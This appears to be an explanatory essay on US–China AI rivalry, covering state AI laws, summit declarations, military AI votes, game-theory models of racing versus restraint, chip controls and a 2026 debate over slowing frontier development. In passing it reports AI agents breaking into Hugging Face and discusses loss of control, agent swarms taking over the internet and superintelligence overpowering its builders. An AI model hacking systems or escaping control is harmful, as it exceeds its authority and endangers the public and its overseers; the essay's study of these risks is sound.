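New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois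 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and a fine of $1 million is trivial to a company with billions in revenue. Still, California's lawmakers imposed duties on one of their state's most valuable industries, which is a stronger sign of concern than a European law whose costs fall largely on foreign companies.

### What Trump said in the autumn of 2026

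Trump's statements about AI changed from month to month. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

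On November 19 in Shenzhen, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. At the same meeting, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Someone who heard only the first and last of these remarks could think Washington was indifferent to AI danger, just as the word "fearmongering" made Beijing seem indifferent. Trump's conduct fits a government that sees some dangers, especially to national security, and doesn't want rules that would slow its companies. The absence of a federal law is stronger evidence of indifference than a remark to reporters.

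### Who signed the summit declarations

Since 2023, four large AI summits have ended with declarations that countries could sign.

- **Bletchley Park, November 2023.** Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed, including the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Russia did not take part.
- **Seoul, May 2024.** Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on setting thresholds for severe risks, such as models that help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign.
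- **Paris, February 2025.** About 60 countries and organizations signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, including China, India and the EU. The United States and Britain refused.
- **New Delhi, February 2026.** More than 80 countries signed, including the United States and China. The declaration relied on voluntary measures.

China's absence from the Seoul statement looks worse than the American absence from the Paris one, because the Seoul statement discussed catastrophic risk in specific terms and the Paris statement barely addressed it. Britain complained that the Paris text did too little on national security, but the United States probably did not want a stricter text. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

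More governments signed the declarations as the declarations required less. Governments gave up almost nothing by signing in New Delhi, and those that refused to sign in Paris might have had good reasons. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of which governments are careful.

### Votes and pledges on military AI

The United States has moved closer to Russia on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a further human decision. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution expressing concern about such weapons by 152 votes to 4. The United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea voted for it, Russia and India voted against, and China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained. In 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a later resolution. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reports in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous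 weapons* that 163 states supported one of these resolutions. None of the resolutions is binding.

States came closer to binding rules on killer robots in Geneva in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked delegates from more than 120 countries to negotiate a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Instead, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026).

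Russia seems to have been the main obstacle to a UN treaty on autonomous weapons. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) named it the day before the talks ended, and advocacy groups told the Associated Press the same. Some versions of the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also list Israel and the United States as opponents. According to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a short summary of a Guardian report, more than 100 states wanted a binding law, but Britain, France and Germany also resisted one. The conference decides by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. States that quietly agree with Russia can let it take the blame, so the public record may understate how many prefer no treaty.

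Voluntary pledges on military AI have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use at The Hague in 2023. A similar number, not including China, endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024. At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

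A government can vote against a UN text on AI and still take AI danger seriously. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the EU objected. The EU enforces the strictest rules on frontier models of any government in the table, so its objection is hard to read as indifference. The dispute was partly about what role the UN should have.

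### Which danger, and at whose expense

Whether foreign governments are more careful than Washington depends on the danger. The EU has stronger law than Washington on loss of control and on AI that gives people weapons knowledge, while Britain and the United States both have skilled testers who lack legal powers. California's law narrows the gap with Europe. The EU also has wider rules on discrimination in hiring or lending, though many have yet to take effect. The difference is smaller for sexual deepfakes, since Congress made it a crime in 2025 to publish them without consent.

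The order of governments from most to least cautious almost reverses for military AI. Britain, France and Germany worry publicly about civilian AI but didn't want a treaty to bind their armed forces, and the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both exempt military systems. The states that pressed hardest for a treaty, such as Austria and New Zealand, have few autonomous weapons to give up.

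The whole comparison has the same problem, which is that it doesn't show what governments would sacrifice for safety. According to Constantin, Reynolds said that writing rules for an industry a country doesn't have is no better than having the industry and no rules. He was exaggerating, because a country with no frontier developer can still set conditions for selling AI there, and the EU's market is large enough to change what American companies do. But such a country has never had to choose between safety and a leading company of its own. No government in the table is known to have ordered a developer to withdraw or withhold a frontier model under these rules, so the strongest kind of evidence, restraint that requires a sacrifice, is missing for all of them.

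Most foreign governments wouldn't make American restraint pointless by disregarding AI danger. Japan or India could ignore every danger of frontier AI without soon overtaking American developers that slowed down. The Gulf states are a more plausible worry because they have the money and electricity for large data centers, and a company that wanted to avoid American rules might try to train its models there. But those data centers depend on advanced American chips, and the American government can block their sale unless the buyer accepts the same safety rules.

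## When rivalry rewards speed and when it rewards caution

If American developers slowed down, only China could soon overtake them. Whether slowing down would be a mistake depends on what China would do and on what each country gains from speed and loses from an accident. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats the rival's behavior separately from these gains and losses. In some situations, a country does best by racing no matter what its rival does. In others, its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do, so a false belief about the rival can start a race that neither side wants.

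### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will decide. The table gives invented payoffs for either country. Higher numbers are better.

| What the two countries do | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 4 |
| My country races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
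| My country slows down alone | 0 | 0 |

In a stag hunt, restraint is each side's best choice if it is confident enough that the other will show restraint too. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone. Suppose a country gets 4 if both sides slow down, 3 if it races while its rival slows down, 2 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If p is the chance that the rival slows down, the expected payoff is 4p for slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) for racing. Slowing down is therefore the better choice when p > 2/3, so a country would do better to slow down if it thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to do so, but to race if it puts the chance at 60 percent.

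Raising the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 4p for every possible value of p. Even a country certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and only 4 by slowing down. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 4 if both slowed down.

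People who say that America can't slow down because China won't are treating the rivalry as a stag hunt, since they imply that America could slow down if China did. In a prisoner's dilemma, America's best choice would be the same whatever China intended. Both countries would still want an agreement, but it would need penalties large enough to deter cheating. In a stag hunt, each side mainly needs good evidence that the other is keeping its word.

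### Close races and hostile rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of how competition reduces safety. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

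A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ, which is no larger than e. The follower can overtake only by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff is therefore about s − Δ if it overtakes and s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader took more precautions than that, the follower would have a reason to overtake, so the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e.

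With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.6 at full enmity would have the same effect. Both countries would be safer if they feared each other's success less, even with the same technology.

The size of the lead depends partly on luck, so the next table gives the chance of disaster averaged over the possible leads. It uses the paper's formulas and assumes that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

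| Teams and enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger here. When capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety, the danger falls in every case because a team gains little by cutting them. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win.

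The percentages come from an invented scale and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model also gives the teams no way to stop or sign an agreement, so it shows how a race affects safety once all the teams are racing, but not whether they had to race.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

The most surprising result in the table is that the race is safest when teams don't know how close it is. A team that learns its rival is close behind knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race, so it has more reason to make that cut than a team without this information.

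Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that information can also help, because two states that discover they are far apart may compete less. If they discover they are close, they may compete harder. The researchers also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

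A safety warning can reveal how far a company has progressed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped people repair the software, but competitors also learned from it that such a model existed. Ding (2026) modeled this situation in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* and found that the companies with the most to lose from a rival's pursuit are the most likely to keep quiet. Rewarding companies for reporting dangers produces more warnings, but it can also make rivals more likely to speed up after each one.

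Ding can't show that Anthropic's warning sped up OpenAI. A clearer example of companies reacting to each other is unrelated to safety. OpenAI reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding also gives a reason not to discourage warnings. If a company's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when the safety benefit outweighs the danger from a faster rival.

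All these results concern information about who is ahead. In a stag hunt, information about whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit can instead raise p above the level at which restraint is the better choice. Governments that want to slow down together therefore have a reason to reveal what they are refraining from and to keep quiet about how advanced their best models are. But inspectors who check that a government is holding back may also learn how advanced its models are.

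### What decides which game it is

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries would choose to race. In their model, each country picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, less than half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons or war.

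Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller. Their paper's title describes only one of these two results.

For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 2. With a shared cost of 1, each country should race whatever the other does. With a shared cost of 3, each should slow down if it expects the other to do so. Slowing down is the better choice when p, a country's confidence that the other will slow down, is greater than the gain divided by the cost. That threshold is 2/3 at a cost of 3, as in the first game above, but only 10 percent at a cost of 20, so a country that greatly fears an accident can slow down with very little trust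 in its rival.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same costs and benefits, which they list as one of the model's limits. Suppose instead that Washington puts the cost at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, so Washington should race too. In this way, the claim that China doesn't see the danger supports the claim that it would keep racing regardless. But suppose Beijing also puts the cost at 3, and Washington wrongly believes Beijing puts it at 1. Washington will then race, Beijing will respond by racing, and each will take the other's conduct as proof that it was right. China's official warnings about loss of control suggest that Beijing sees some cost, but they don't show how much.

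Another assumption of the model is that a second racer adds no danger. Once China accelerates, the United States suffers the full harm of 3 whether it races or not, so it may as well race. If a second reckless program instead raised the harm from 3 to 6, the United States would get 1 by slowing down alone and 0 by joining the race. It should then slow down whatever China did. People who call restraint pointless because China is racing are assuming that American recklessness would add little to the danger from Chinese recklessness. That seems unlikely, since two careless programs have more chances to go wrong than one.

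In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and they earn ordinary returns from AI along the way. The gain stays at 2 and the cost at 1, the values that made the single game a prisoner's dilemma. When each country picks one pace and keeps to it, and AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint can last only if it earns at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 10 percent, it needs to earn only about 0.11 more, so an agreement is easier to keep while AGI looks distant.

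Even the smaller difference may be hard to achieve, because companies usually expect to earn more by moving faster. Rival countries can also support restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but this works only if they can detect cheating. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise found that shared dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

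### The case that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want to race. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. Governments understand this, and they care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions. They argue that anyone who accepts them should fear the race for three reasons:

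- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centers or chip factories before the leader finishes.
- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the country that built it. A lasting advantage would probably require very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people who controlled such a system could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

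They conclude that the game is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 if both countries hold back, 1 if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (The paper's table swaps the last two, contradicting its text.) With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than one in nine.

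Another of their examples shows why a frightened country might still race. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that wants to survive will choose the 10 percent risk. But if inspections lowered the 20 percent estimate to 5 percent, the same government would hold back.

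This argument works well if superintelligence would give the winner total military dominance. It is weaker if the advantage would be large but limited, since all three dangers would then be smaller. It also depends on governments wanting safety more than dominance. A leader who would accept a serious risk of catastrophe for a chance to rule the world would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

The danger of war is uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that officials who regard superintelligence as science fiction would attack a nuclear-armed rival to prevent it. They think an attack becomes more likely if the rival's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly.

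### How much winning is worth

The case for racing is strongest if the winner keeps its advantage permanently. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's success more. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that AI lacks the deterrent effect that kept nuclear weapons unused. A country can hold a nuclear bomb in reserve to deter an attack, but if the first superintelligence wins as soon as someone switches it on, the loser cannot retaliate.

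*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 forum post, quotes Ash and replies with a formula. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from losing control and q the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival has stopped, building superintelligence is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and not building it is worth 0. Building is therefore the better choice only if q is less than W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, q must be below 10 percent. The formula omits the harm from losing to the rival, because a rival that has stopped can't win.

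Fear of losing still matters, because it raises the confidence a country needs in its rival before it stops. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent and the harm is nine times the value of winning. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, stopping is the better choice when the rival is at least 44 percent likely to stop. If losing is three times as bad, that threshold rises to about 62 percent. Trust therefore still matters under Ash's argument, though it is harder to establish.

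The winner also might not dominate. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. A country can also make coming second less frightening. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI whatever happens in the race. In RAND's first model, such preparation would raise B and so reduce the gain from accelerating.

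### Who gets hurt in an accident

A shared danger makes cooperation worthwhile, but it also makes a country's safety depend on its rival. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, Americans could suffer as much as Chinese people, however careful American laboratories had been.

Other accidents mostly hurt the country that causes them, as a faulty AI system might by shutting down the power grid it manages. In the RAND example, suppose each country pays the cost of 3 only for its own acceleration. If China slows down, the United States gets 6 by slowing down and 5 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 4 by slowing down and 3 by racing. Slowing down is then better whatever China does. The argument that China makes American restraint pointless is therefore weakest for rules against accidents at home, and strongest for a pause meant to prevent a worldwide loss of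 control.

If a follower can easily steal or imitate the leader's model, being second is less of a disadvantage. In the RAND example, raising B from 2 to 6 halves the gain from accelerating, so with a shared cost of 3, a country needs only a one in three chance of its rival's restraint to hold back itself. It may even prefer to let its rival go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that companies sometimes delay a launch to learn from a competitor's, though the rewards for being first can also lead them to launch too early. But copying also shortens the leader's lead, and it may put a dangerous model in the hands of people who take fewer precautions.

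### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people who take AI danger seriously still want the United States to stay as far ahead as possible, because a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this. At full enmity, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.8 lowers the chance of disaster from 70 percent to 20 percent.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also found that a lead can make a country more cautious. Some of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They assume that a pause is completely safe and that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. They then vary the size of the lead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about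 what building superintelligence takes. Four outcomes are possible:

- if the harm is great enough, both countries pause whatever the other does;
- if it is somewhat smaller, they are in a stag hunt;
- if they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race;
- if one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

The last outcome illustrates both the argument for a lead, that the leader has room to be careful, and the main objection, that its caution gives the follower an opportunity. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a lagging country usually won't use a risky technology before it catches up if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. The danger comes from a follower that is both very hostile and fairly close behind.

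*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. The researchers paired up volunteers and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Every unsafe move increased the player's risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

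The effect of the opponent's last move was strong, but the effect of being behind was less certain because it depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. They had planned to test whether higher risk or players' attitudes to risk changed behavior, and found no evidence that either did. They found the rivalry effects later, while exploring the data, which makes a chance result more likely. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, and volunteers playing for small stakes may behave differently from governments.

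A lead can also do more harm than good if it creates a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, if Washington doubled its lead from 0.15 to 0.3 by means that doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level would stay at 0.3. Spying could also wipe out the lead. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager suggest using the lead to strike a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. Whether such a bargain can hold depends on the size of the lead.

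A lead in AI development can make AI safer, but only if the leader uses some of that time to take precautions. Someone who wants a lead for the sake of safety should therefore want to slow down at some point while still ahead.

### Where the models depart from reality

Nearly all these models treat a country as one player, but an American company's closest competitor is often another American company. The United States may be well ahead of China while its leading company is barely ahead of the next one. The company's narrow lead tempts it to cut corners, and a larger national lead wouldn't change that.

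*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between companies. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, they put a larger share into speed and a smaller share into safety. Once the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because each would bear much of the danger if a competitor got there first. A government can change this race without a treaty by setting the same safety rules for all its own companies. Those rules might let China catch up somewhat, but they would reduce a danger that comes from domestic competition rather than from China.

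Treating a government as a single player also overlooks the different interests of presidents, legislators, generals and company directors. An official may gain from a race that harms the country. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, which doesn't describe the United States or China well. Their model also gives both countries the same prize for being first. If Beijing cares more about using AI widely than about being first, as its plans suggest, the prize is worth less to it than to Washington, and China may be easier to persuade than the model implies.

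Above all, the value of winning, the harm from losing control and the chance of either are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that speed serves even their own interests. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that the contest with China isn't worth running. These models also leave out some arguments for speed. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that faster development could stabilize relations between nuclear powers.

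The models can't establish whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a small change in the guesses they rely on can turn one into the other. They are more useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent. According to the forum post's formula, someone who sees a 25 percent chance of losing control and would still build superintelligence after China had verifiably stopped must think that losing control is less than three times as bad as winning is good.

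## How suspicion has shaped what governments do

A government that wrongly expects its rival to race may start racing first, and the rival may then race in reply. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this kind of escalation in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Several steps in the AI rivalry fit his account, although for some the only evidence is that one event followed another.

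### The spiral model and the missile gap

In a security dilemma, one state's precautions frighten another. Jervis's spiral model explains how this can escalate. Each government knows that its own moves are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms anyway, the government concludes that the rival must have hostile plans. Both sides reason this way, so each takes the other's new precautions as more proof of bad intentions.

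Jervis contrasted this with a deterrence model, which fits a rival that really is aggressive, sees concessions as weakness and may be encouraged by them. Pressure may restrain such a rival, but it alarms a frightened state that concessions may calm. Both kinds of state build weapons, so a government often has to choose a policy before it knows which kind it faces.

Jervis later argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI seems to meet at least the second condition. The same chips can help design drugs, repair software or break into another country's power grid, so a rival that sees a new data center can't tell what its owner will do with it.

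The American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s is a well-known example of a false estimate feeding an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In early 1960, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 long-range missiles ready to launch by the middle of 1961. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year claiming that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, while the United States had several dozen.

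By then Kennedy had already sped up the American program, which eventually put 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The Soviet Union, now far behind, sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 and then built up its own long-range force. Americans were right to see the Soviet Union as an adversary, but they were wrong about how many missiles it had and corrected the mistake once they could count them.

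Chinese AI is easier to measure than Soviet missiles were, because anyone can download and test many of the models. But outsiders can't test the models that Chinese and American laboratories don't release.

### Chips and self-reliance

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules also applied to many products made outside the United States and drew Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment, into the dispute against their will, as Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review. Later rules changed the performance limits and restricted sales to Chinese companies throughout the chip supply chain. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits.

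American officials saw these controls as defensive. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on them in Biden's White House, later testified for Anthropic before a Senate committee. He called access to chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor that could let the Communist Party close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He also thought Biden had acted too slowly.

Chinese officials saw the controls as an attempt to hold their country back, and Huawei began rebuilding the chip supply chain inside China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

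The table separates the evidence for each step in this cycle from what people infer.

| Step | Evidence | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of China led to chip controls | Biden's advisers told reporters that their AI policy aimed to keep China from getting ahead | How much fear of AGI mattered beside ordinary military worries |
| Chip controls pushed China toward self-reliance | Beijing subsidizes Chinese chips and limits imports of American ones | How much it would have done anyway, since its goals for domestic chips date from at least 2015 |
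| Chip controls led China to restrict minerals | In December 2024 China banned sales of gallium and germanium to the United States a day after new controls | Whether its 2025 limits on rare earths answered the chip controls or new American tariffs |
| The 2025 AI Action Plan weakened Chinese advocates of guardrails | A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said so, according to Samm Sacks | Whether any official changed course because of the plan |
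| Chip controls blocked cooperation on safety | Chinese commentators cite the controls when they reject American proposals | Whether Beijing would have agreed to more without them |

The Action Plan's effect matters most for safety but has the least evidence behind it. Samm Sacks's account in Transformer is plausible, because it is harder for an official to argue for more safety rules when the rival has just announced a race for "global dominance". But TC260 has published two more versions of its safety framework since then, each with stronger language on loss of control. Advocates of guardrails might have achieved more without the plan, but it did not stop this work.

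The Carnegie Endowment also warned against blaming everything on rivalry. It noted hawkish attitudes in both countries but thought that motivation within China to address catastrophic risks might be limited anyway, because leaders prioritized economic growth.

American pressure alone does not easily explain what happened after Washington eased its controls. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, China refused to buy H20 chips when the Trump administration allowed their sale again, so lifting the restriction did not restore the earlier trade. As with the H200, Beijing may have feared another cutoff, which would fit the spiral model, or it may have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

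### The slowdown debate of 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

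Some signers worried about the race itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

Amodei had expressed a similar fear in 2017, when he said that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

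The essay proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

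Amodei wanted the United States to keep its lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making tools out of China, act against smugglers, and limit Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers over the internet. He believed these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line Chinese newspapers quickly quoted.

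American politicians responded within days, and most of them mentioned China. Trump said on September 13 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Johnson warned the same day that losing the American edge would be a "national security threat", as Chen reports. Two days later he told Reuters that there could be no moratorium. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should answer for what they create but that staying ahead of China was important, according to Qi. Earlier in 2026 he had written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

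These refusals also had a reason unrelated to China. Trump called AI's critics "very negative forces" and said that the disasters they described would not happen. Someone who believes that has no reason to slow down, even if there is no rival to race against.

On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. He also proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader limits on the pace of frontier development. He still rejected a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

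The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, had called it "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was seeking rules that would favor itself. Sacks could make that objection even if Beijing had already agreed to slow down, because it has nothing to do with China.

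The White House accepted part of Amodei's program. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Evaluators barely slow a company down, which may be why they gained support and limits on pace did not.

### How Chinese commentators read the proposal

China's Commerce Ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy, although Trump had just played down the call for a slowdown. Jervis thought this error was common because governments tend to see a rival as more united and deliberate than it is, while being well aware of disagreements at home.

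The more careful Chinese critics point to a tension in Amodei's essay. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology analyst Xiang Ligang notes that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argues that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people think its technology will decide the future of civilization. Liu still thinks people should take the long-term risks seriously.

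Others distrusted the whole American debate. Li Yong, a trade researcher, told Qi that companies were using talk of runaway AI to excuse investments that had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans always assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Chinese commentators were doing much the same when they assumed that a call to slow down must be a trick.

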